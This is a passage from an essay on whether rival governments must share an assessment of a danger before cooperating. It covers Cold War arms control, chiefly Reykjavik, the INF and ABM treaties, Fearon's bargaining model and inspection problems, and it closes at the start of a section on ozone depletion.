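Soviet planners had reached a similar conclusion on their own. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton of the National Security Archive in Washington, describes studies by a General Staff research institute in 1968 and 1972. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day in a European war. The studies found that on a nuclear battlefield troops could not advance even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation. But party doctrine held that socialism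 would win any war with capitalism, so the planners went on writing victory into their scenarios. Experts in Moscow had therefore known for more than a decade that nuclear war was futile, but this had not led to a treaty like the one of 1987.

### Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of the century. The United States and the Soviet Union would first halve their strategic weapons, those that could reach the other's homeland, within five to eight years and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear states would give up short-range battlefield weapons and stop nuclear tests. From 1995 they would eliminate their remaining nuclear weapons.

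The Soviet plan to abolish nuclear weapons came from the General Staff, whose chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had prepared it in secret since the spring of 1985. Its drafters put the chance of American acceptance close to zero and wanted to use the offer as propaganda. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would still have its advantage in conventional forces. Some American officials had made a similar calculation in 1981, when Reagan offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped those it already had. In both capitals, officials wrote offers for the other side to refuse, and then a leader treated them as genuine. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev thought that Gorbachev also saw a way to trap his own generals, who could hardly object to deep cuts after proposing abolition.

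Reagan wrote in his diary about Gorbachev's plan that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". At a meeting in early February, some officials wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt, but Reagan refused. The allies objected to the plan, however, and the State Department and the Pentagon fought over the reply. Reagan's letter of 22 February addressed only the medium-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed the rest, and in April he asked visiting congressmen why nobody would test his intentions by accepting. Both leaders then wanted abolition, but they did not fully share a threat assessment, because Gorbachev could not see that Reagan took him seriously.

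### Reykjavik

The American government also misread Gorbachev. In September 1986 he asked for a quick meeting, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), a collection of records from both sides, includes a White House forecast that Gorbachev would be coy and that Reagan might have to draw him out. The State Department hoped at best for a limit on missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. But Gorbachev had told his staff several times in one meeting that he aimed to eliminate nuclear weapons.

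He arrived with an offer to halve strategic arms, remove medium-range missiles from Europe and leave the British and French weapons out of the count. In return both sides would promise not to withdraw from the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years. On the first afternoon, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session, Reagan was still bargaining over 100 medium-range warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere. By the end of the second day the two sides had exchanged these texts:

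| | American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, bombers included |
| Missile defence until then | Research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permits | No testing in space; research and testing in laboratories only |
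| Afterwards | Either side may deploy defences | The two sides negotiate a solution |

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session records the argument over these texts. When Gorbachev asked why the American text mentioned only ballistic missiles in the second period, Reagan said he had misunderstood what the Soviets wanted and would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft the agreement and that Gorbachev come to the United States to sign it.

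Then Gorbachev returned to the word "laboratory". He said he would look like a fool if he went home having agreed to scrap his missiles while the Americans tested a space defence that might destroy any he had left. Reagan replied that no missiles would be left to destroy, that some madman might build new ones, and that he had promised Americans not to give up SDI. He asked for the concession as a personal favour, and Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle. Neither moved, and the meeting ended. Reagan wrote in his diary, which Klein quotes, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

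Reagan and Gorbachev agreed about how bad nuclear war would be, but disagreed about what would make it more likely while they disarmed. Reagan feared that a cheat or a madman would have a few hidden missiles, and he wanted a missile defense to protect against them. Gorbachev feared that one power would still have a missile defense after the other had given up its nuclear weapons. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust", which the leaders' shared horror of nuclear weapons did not create.

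The two governments also disagreed about what the leaders had said. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told reporters that Reagan had let the Soviet delegation believe he wanted to abolish every nuclear weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position*. The American record, now public, supports his account. But the White House directive that Reagan signed on 3 November, after the summit, omitted the exchange and kept only the aim of eliminating ballistic missiles. By then Gorbachev was willing to allow some testing outside laboratories, though not in space. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, broke within weeks and left Reagan too weak to reopen the larger deal.

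### What scientists agreed on

Apart from the basic physics, experts on the two sides shared no assessment that could have produced the leaders' agreement about nuclear war. Shared knowledge of the physics can't explain why policy changed in the 1980s, because scientists on both sides had known about blast, fire and radiation since the 1940s. The two governments had still built more than 60,000 warheads between them.

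Nuclear winter was a new idea in December 1983, when Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents, even in summer. They thought 100 megatons exploded over cities, a tiny part of the existing arsenals, might be enough. A group at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, using a climate model adapted from an American one, also found severe cooling. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a fuller model that included the heat stored in the oceans and found a much milder effect, closer to autumn than to winter. More recent models have again produced severe estimates, but researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air.

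People also drew opposite policies from the prediction of nuclear winter. Sagan wanted both arsenals cut below the level that might set it off, while the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the prospect made deterrence and missile defence more important. Reagan mentioned the idea in a newspaper interview in February 1985, comparing it to a volcanic eruption that had left the world without a summer. Gorbachev said many years later that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. The models may have strengthened Gorbachev's resolve, but Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945, and neither man mentioned nuclear winter in the American record of the final session at Reykjavik.

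Experts came closer to a consensus on missile defence. A Soviet government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also led the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which worked with American colleagues and published reports on SDI. Soviet scientists argued that an attacker could defeat a missile defence with decoys, spinning missiles or faster-burning rockets, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. In December 1985 Velikhov told reporters that Soviet countermeasures would be twice as cost-effective as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. Many American physicists were just as doubtful, but Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, supported the program, and official studies were more hopeful.

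These doubts did not unite the two leaders. Reagan believed in SDI anyway, and Gorbachev made limiting it a condition for everything else, despite hearing that it could probably never work. Podvig's explanation is that Soviet leaders doubted they could hold back their own defence industry if the Americans went ahead. In July 1985 the industry had won approval for large missile-defence and space-weapon programs, so a limit on SDI would have restrained Soviet weapons designers too. The Velikhov commission's scepticism had not stopped them, and the industry may have used a recommendation for further research in internal reports to support its case.

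### Did scientists persuade Gorbachev to drop the link?

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists had much to do with this decision, and that Soviet physicists in contact with Western colleagues supplied the argument that the Soviet Union could safely ignore SDI. The Soviet state was hard for outsiders to influence, but it was so centralised that a leader who listened could act on the advice at once.

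The timing of events that month suggests that Andrei Sakharov may have influenced Gorbachev. Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, had just returned from almost seven years of internal exile. On 11 February he met von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, who ran an American arms control group, in his Moscow flat. Stone urged him to tell Gorbachev to ignore SDI and take the arms cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. A few days later Sakharov made the argument publicly at a scientists' forum on disarmament, where Soviet strategists criticised him for it. In *Perestroika*, his book of that year, Gorbachev wrote that he discussed the forum with his Politburo colleagues and that they then decided to separate the issues.

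Von Hippel helped to organise the forum, so he may be inclined to credit it, and Gorbachev had a reason to present a concession to the Americans as a response to world opinion. Savranskaya and Blanton put more weight on a memorandum that Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev on 25 February, the day before the Politburo decided. Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics. He reasoned that Reagan would leave office in January 1989, that the Republican right was strong, and that Gorbachev had to sign a smaller agreement first if he wanted a treaty on strategic arms from Reagan.

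The scientific argument was also much older than the decision. Velikhov's commission had reported before 1985, and in March 1986 Gorbachev wondered aloud whether the Soviet Union should stop being so afraid of SDI. In early 1986 he told Senator Edward Kennedy that a separate agreement on medium-range missiles was possible (Los Angeles Times, 1986), but at Reykjavik he tied the issues together again. His estimate of the Americans was part of what changed in the following four months. Savranskaya and Blanton think his growing trust after two summits may have mattered more than the scientific argument.

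The scientists' influence was probably real but smaller than Evangelista suggests. Their work made the concession safe to consider, but the urgency came from Yakovlev's. They helped convince Gorbachev that he could sign a treaty without settling the dispute over missile defence, which Reagan still believed in and Gorbachev still disliked.

### The treaty of 1987

The treaty was finished less than ten months after Gorbachev dropped the link. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169. Earlier Soviet negotiators would have refused to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans.

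Gorbachev reached the treaty by overruling his own experts. In April 1987 he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to include the Oka, a new missile that Soviet engineers had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. They left Akhromeyev out of the part of the meeting where they conceded it. The defence minister called the decision a state crime. He lost his post in May, after a West German teenager got past the air defences and landed a small plane beside Red Square. The Soviet military protested until a week before the signing. The Americans had some grounds for insisting that the treaty cover the Oka. An internal Soviet paper of October 1987 put the range of one version at up to 600 kilometres, and its drafters advised against telling the Americans.

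Inspection made such concealment less dangerous. In March 1987 the Soviet side proposed inspections at any time and place, more than the Americans were ready to accept. Under the final treaty, each side's inspectors visited the other's missile bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories. These rights lasted thirteen years. The Biological Weapons Convention included no such rights. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet attitude to verification as a symbol of growing trust.

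The treaty was also deeper, by the measure of Downs and colleagues, than most earlier arms agreements. Both countries gave up modern missiles that they had recently deployed and would presumably have kept without it. But the treaty covered only a small part of their arsenals. Abolition would have been far deeper, and it required an agreement on the future of missile defence that the leaders could not reach.

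### Economic strain, missiles, protest and a new leader

Other explanations of the treaty do not depend on what the leaders thought of nuclear war. The most popular is Soviet economic weakness, which Reagan himself expected to lead to a deal. Gorbachev did consider the arms race ruinous. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev meant to revive the country by freeing it from that burden. But Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet answer to it had added much to the cost. Most of the Soviet projects were older than SDI, and many of the new ones never got past the planning stage. In the internal discussions he studied, moving money to civilian uses became a prominent subject only around 1988, after the main decisions. Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want cuts of some kind, but it does not explain why he accepted such unequal ones in 1987.

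The American missiles in Europe explain more about the form of the treaty. Gorbachev called the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, "a gun pressed to our temple". He could get it removed only by giving up Soviet missiles, and much of the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the Pershing II. Without the 1983 deployments, the United States would have had little to trade, although the Soviets at first responded by walking out, and there were no talks for more than a year.

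Protest mattered mainly in the United States and allied countries. Huge demonstrations against nuclear weapons in the United States and Western Europe made arms control popular, and Shultz called abolition a "political hot button". In Congress, Senator Sam Nunn warned that SDI would lose much of its funding if Reagan reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space. That warning helped Gorbachev, who could count on Congress for some of what he had failed to get at Reykjavik. According to von Hippel, Yakovlev's memorandum also drew on European and American opinion.

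Of the possible explanations, Gorbachev's own change of mind is the hardest to leave out. His predecessors faced the same weak economy and, from late 1983, the same American missiles, and they had access to the same scientists. Roald Sagdeev, one of Velikhov's deputies, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Yuri Andropov brought Velikhov into the party's policy groups and that Konstantin Chernenko signed letters to Sagan. Neither leader came close to a treaty, though the comparison is imperfect because both were ill and ruled for little more than a year. Still, Gorbachev chose new advisers, pushed the generals aside and learned by talking to foreign leaders. In March 1987 Thatcher told him that the Soviet forces in Europe, together with the memory of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, frightened Europeans. He repeated this to the Politburo several times.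 Haas had excluded such information about other people's fears from the advice that experts give.

### Whose assessment the two sides shared

This case is a counterexample to the claim that rival governments can agree only after their scientists do. Reagan's conviction came from his religion and his imagination, and Gorbachev's came from several sources, including Soviet science. The American and Soviet experts who agreed on missile defence failed to convince Reagan. Many nuclear strategy experts in both governments opposed abolition and had to give way for the treaty to happen.

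The Reagan–Gorbachev case is much weaker evidence against the claim that governments must share an assessment of the danger. Both leaders believed that nuclear war was unwinnable, said so together in 1985, and signed a treaty two years later. This can be read as supporting the claim, provided that the people who must share the assessment are the ones who decide. But the two leaders shared only part of an assessment. They disagreed about whether missile defence made war more or less likely, which is a large part of assessing the danger. If rivals had to share a full assessment before cooperating, there would have been no treaty.

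The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, is even harder to explain by a shared view of the danger. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), both governments invoked "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should have a reason to strike first, but they differed significantly over what it required of a treaty. The final text embodied the American idea because the United States had become the stronger party, so power produced a deep agreement without a common view.

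The shared belief was not enough for abolition either. The smaller treaty went through because the leaders had less to settle, and because each government could want it for other reasons. The United States wanted to remove the Soviet missiles aimed at its allies, and the Soviet Union wanted to remove the Pershings.

### What became of the agreements

In Washington, Reagan's goal of abolishing nuclear weapons did not outlast his presidency, because he had never persuaded the officials who would have had to carry it out. Any agreement that depends on two leaders runs the same risk, including any that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may reach. The INF Treaty remained in force after Reagan and Gorbachev left office and the Soviet Union ended, because the Senate had approved it and the missiles had been destroyed.

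The INF Treaty lasted until 2019. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that other countries had the kinds of missiles Russia had given up, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side could send inspectors to settle the question because the treaty's inspection rights had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Some American officials also wanted to be free to match China's missiles, which the treaty had never limited.

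The agreements on strategic weapons have also ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, the issue that had blocked a deal at Reykjavik. START expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

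The Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought has lasted better than the treaties. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

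## Agreements that each side accepts for its own reasons

The American and Soviet governments wanted the INF Treaty for different reasons, and neither had to accept the other's. Judges often reach agreements of this kind, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named in the title of his 1995 paper, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*.

Sunstein observed that people settling a legal dispute often agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, but not on a fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstract principle, they turn to something more specific. Two judges may rule the same police search unlawful, one because she regards privacy as a basic right and the other because an earlier court ruled against a similar search. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely theorised because the people making them leave the deeper reasons unsettled.

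Conversely, people may agree on an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that such agreements make it possible to write constitutions. Rivals use both kinds of agreement. In the START negotiations, for example, each side could read "strategic stability" in its own way.

The comparison with judges is limited because officials will enforce a court's ruling even if the judges disagreed about the reasons for it, whereas nobody enforces a treaty between two great powers. Each power therefore needs a continuing reason of its own to keep the treaty, and usually a way to find out whether the other is keeping it too.

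### Three beliefs behind an agreement

Rivals who sign an agreement may believe that the danger is real, that the deal serves their own side, and that they would notice if the other side cheated. The claim that rivals must agree on a danger before they cooperate concerns the first belief, but some rivals have signed agreements without sharing it.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are an example. Diplomats tried to identify the "offensive" weapons that made war more likely, but each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. According to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the diplomats never agreed on definitions. The great powers limited large warships anyway, because these were expensive and hard to hide. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected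 to hear of any new one. The treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, even though the powers never agreed on what made battleships dangerous.

An agreement cannot last long unless each side believes that it serves its own interests. Soviet leaders thought that signing the biological weapons ban served them but keeping it did not, so they signed and cheated. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that this belief is missing today. In his account, the United States wants to preserve the international order, while China and Russia want to change it and do not want "stability" as Washington defines it. He concludes that these opposing objectives make meaningful arms control impossible.

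Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong. Soviet leaders did not accept the American idea of a stable world in 1972 either, but they still found limits worth signing. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* looks beyond American and Russian experience and concludes that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calmer ones. But he would be right about any government that expected to gain more from an unrestrained arms race than from any limit on offer.

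A government can accept an agreement without believing that cheating would be noticed if it would keep to the terms whatever the other side did, as the United States did with biological weapons. When the other side's cheating would do serious harm, governments have rarely gone without some way to detect it.

### How the idea of limiting missile defences reached Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 is the best case for the view that experts influence rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two missile-defence sites each, one near the capital and one near a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. They also promised not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

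Two governments had thus promised to leave most of their own citizens undefended. The theory behind this builds on the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A defence that protects cities weakens the other side's retaliation, so the other side builds more missiles to make sure enough get through. A good defence might also tempt its owner to strike first in a crisis, as Soviet leaders later feared SDI would. If the theory is right, two enemies have a common interest in remaining vulnerable.

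Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), traced the treaty to an epistemic community that was American, not international. It included economists and mathematicians from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and physicists who had served in wartime weapons laboratories. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. Directing the staff of a 1957 government defence study convinced Jerome Wiesner that nobody could protect the American people in a global nuclear war. The members belonged to several factions, but they shared views that set them against rivals, including strategists who believed nuclear wars could be fought and won.

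In Adler's account, the experts developed the ideas, and the American government chose them as its basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the treaty. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not check the theories against experience. They relied on abstract models that looked "scientific" (Adler's quotation marks). Adler also thought his approach explained why the superpowers conceived of their cooperation as arms control.

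Some of the ideas spread through meetings of scientists. Americans and Soviets had discussed missile defence since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on science and world affairs. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued that a determined enemy could defeat any missile defence and that building one would set off a race between offence and defence, and proposed a treaty. He names two senior Soviet scientists in connection with these conversations, including Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet nuclear fusion research.

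### Moscow's own reasons

Soviet leaders did not quickly accept the American theory. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin defended them as weapons that save lives. By then, American scientists had been making the opposite case to Soviet colleagues for three years.

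The official Soviet position changed in June 1968, when Andrei Gromyko announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. Three days earlier, the US Senate had refused to delay an American missile defence. Three days is too short for a great power to reverse its policy, so the vote cannot be the whole explanation, but the Soviets had known about the American plans since Washington announced them the previous September. The Americans had better computers and radars, and a treaty would stop them from turning that lead into a working defence.

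The Soviet Union's own system was also disappointing. Engineers began building a defence around Moscow in the early 1960s but completed only about half of the planned launchers. The system could not cope with decoys or with the multiple-warhead missiles that the United States was then developing. Soviet leaders would therefore give up little by accepting limits, and they would stop the United States from building a system that might work better.

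After 1972, Soviet leaders seem to have accepted the treaty's limit without accepting the whole American theory. A government that believed in mutual vulnerability would have had little reason to protect its people in other ways, but the Soviet Union went on spending heavily on civil defence and on air defences against bombers, and it modernised the system around Moscow. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials admitted the violation in 1989.

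Many American supporters of the ABM Treaty had other reasons too. Nixon disliked leaving Americans undefended and valued the American system partly as something to trade, while Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, because there was no solid consensus on what arms control was for. Some supporters want disarmament, some stability, and some an advantage over the rival. The treaty's creators and supporters advanced all three.

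Adler's account convincingly explains why the American position took the form it did and how officials could defend a ban on protecting their own cities. It is weaker on Moscow, and he published it before historians could read most of the Soviet records. Soviet generals could see without help from American theorists that an American defence would stop some of their missiles. The scientists' contacts may have mattered in a narrower way, by making a treaty against defences a familiar idea before Soviet leaders had a use for one.

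It is unclear how much the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty changed what the two sides would have done anyway. The United States closed its only missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it, because Congress did not think it was worth the cost. The United States might have given up missile defence for a while even without the treaty.

Leaving their reasons unsettled also caused problems for the parties later. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted tests in space that earlier administrations had thought it banned. Because the two governments had never agreed on the treaty's purpose, they could not appeal to it to settle the matter. Reagan and Gorbachev were still arguing over whether to confine testing to laboratories when they met at Reykjavik in 1986.

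### Agreements on a procedure

Rivals need even less common ground to agree on a procedure. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which became known as the hotline.

The two governments still blamed each other for the crisis, but they only had to agree that their leaders might one day need to reach each other quickly. This was close to a coordination game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Neither could gain much by neglecting its end of the line, so they didn't need inspectors.

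The hotline was useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the planes leaving American carriers were going to its aid. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken them for the start of an attack on Soviet allies. But either leader could still lie or ignore a message.

The two governments gave opposite accounts of what had nearly caused a war. A defender of the claim that rivals must agree on a danger before they cooperate could say that both feared an accidental war, but counting that as agreement weakens the claim.

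The Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by telling naval officers how to behave. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over ships or pretended to attack them. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the agreement, and the American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed it in Moscow one day before the ABM Treaty was signed.

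The agreement told crews to follow the international rules against collisions, to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Officers from both navies would meet every year to review complaints. The negotiators left out a minimum distance between ships because they could not agree on one. Both navies wanted to stop losing ships and aircraft to accidents, and the Soviet navy, which had only recently begun to operate across the world's oceans, may also have wanted recognition as an equal.

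Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet coastal waters. The agreement had never settled that dispute, and both navies kept using the agreement after the collisions. It was shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues, since neither side gave up a ship. But it changed how captains behaved, and they could see any violation for themselves.

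### Bargaining over the terms

Arms limits are harder, because each side is giving up something it might want. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that most negotiations involve both a coordination game and a prisoners' dilemma, because states must first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt and then enforce the one they chose. Many scholars had treated cooperation as one or the other.

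In his model, two states choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. Both lose something every year they go without a deal, and each waits for the other to give in. Once one concedes, they enter a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which either can cheat until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good. A state will keep the deal if

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which a side discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating, a is its yearly gain while it cheats, c is its yearly loss when cooperation has broken down, and z is its yearly benefit from the deal.

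Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 2, c is 0.25, and both states discount the future at 10 percent a year. If they split a yearly benefit of 1 evenly, the deal holds as long as each would detect the other's cheating within about four years. If one state receives only 0.2, it will be tempted to cheat unless the other would detect it within a little over two years.

A government that expects little harm from having no agreement has a low c, although Fearon himself treats this cost as a measure of power. In the even split above, if one state expected no harm from going without a deal, the other would need to be able to detect cheating within three years instead of four. The less worried state can also hold out longer, so it tends to get the terms it prefers.

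In Fearon's model, therefore, rivals who assess a danger differently can still cooperate, on terms that favour the less worried side and with quicker detection of cheating. Each side must prefer some deal to none, but their reasons can differ. Different assessments can still delay a deal, because neither side can be sure how worried the other is, which gives each a reason to play down its own fears. A shared assessment might therefore shorten the bargaining.

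A state that cares about the future is less tempted to cheat, but it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer. In the model, when bargaining drags on, halving the discount rate doubles the expected wait for an agreement.

Fearon found that once two sides could monitor each other, agreeing on terms was often the greater obstacle to arms control. By July 1963 the superpowers had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and were stuck on inspections. They then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but did not ban underground tests. Either side could resume testing if the other did. By the time of the SALT talks, which produced the ABM Treaty, satellites had mostly solved the monitoring problem, and the negotiators argued instead about the number and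 location of defence sites and which missiles to count.

Fearon warned that cases like these cannot show which obstacle matters more in general. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the record of negotiations leaves out many cases where enforcement was the obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, by contrast, argues that both sides must be open in principle to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it.

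In the 1950s neither condition held. Soviet leaders refused inspectors, and John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, thought the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output. He knew the arms race was expensive but believed the United States could afford it for longer. Agreeing with the Soviets about the horrors of nuclear war would not have changed his mind.

Fearon also writes that new "consensual scientific knowledge" can reveal benefits from cooperation, as it did in environmental treaties. But a new government, the rising cost of an arms race or a new technology such as the satellite can reveal them too.

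### Inspections that expose secrets

Governments can verify agreements from outside, with spies and satellites, or they can ask the other side to admit inspectors and hand over records. This cooperation can in principle make cheating almost impossible to hide. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states still sign so few arms control agreements.

One explanation for why rivals struggle to agree on arms control is that inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. An acceptable agreement has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side could use what it learned to win a war. Governments can limit weapons without inspectors when the weapons are easy to watch from outside. Otherwise, a deal depends on whether inspectors can check for compliance without learning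 other secrets, and sometimes no level of inspection is both adequate and safe.

Between the wars, the British government believed that limits on armies and air forces would need inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. But inspectors would have discovered how small Britain's stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related difficulty with technology that has both civilian and military uses. Governments want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits.

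Coe and Vaynman also compare two American proposals. In 1964 the United States suggested freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their current numbers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so the two governments limited launchers without inspectors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of satellites. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, but by 1972 it had caught up. Fearon's explanation, that the terms had been unacceptable, also fits this case.

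Their theory implies that rivals can cooperate in more cases than the precondition claim allows. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, even if they distrusted each other or one of them wanted to overturn the existing order. They could also disagree about the danger, as long as both saw arming or war as costly and a deal as a way to avoid that cost.

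But Coe and Vaynman assume that both governments know how much each would gain or lose from a war and from inspections. Their account of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when one government does not. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security service that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Both governments understood what such weapons could do, but the Americans had largely failed to see how dangerous the inspections were to Saddam.

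In the INF negotiations, the two sides did come to agree about the risks of inspection. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide disorder. The hardest technical problem was a factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked much alike, and the Soviet Union did not want Americans to examine the SS-25. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart in their closed canisters. They explained to Soviet specialists how it worked and what it would record.

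## Ozone and climate change: less certain science, stronger treaty

The American engineers who explained their missile scanner to Soviet specialists were helping with a treaty that their leaders already wanted. Scientists matter more when the danger is environmental, because without them governments might not know that it exists. People can't see the ozone layer thinning or tell from their local weather that the whole planet is warming. If agreement among experts leads governments to cooperate against any kind of danger, it should do so against environmental ones.

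The two best-known cases don't fit the expectation that more agreement about a danger leads to more cooperation against it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about how much harm chemicals had done to the ozone layer. In 2021 governments approved a statement by the UN's climate panel that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. But the world emitted about as much greenhouse gas in 2025 as in 2024.

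### What scientists knew in September 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents because they are cheap and hardly react with anything. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, pointed out that nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then repeat this, destroying many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

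Chemists could reproduce these reactions in the laboratory, and measurements showed CFCs building up in the air. But nobody could say with confidence how much ozone the world would lose. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 16 percent. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. No one had yet shown that ozone had declined worldwide, or that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground.

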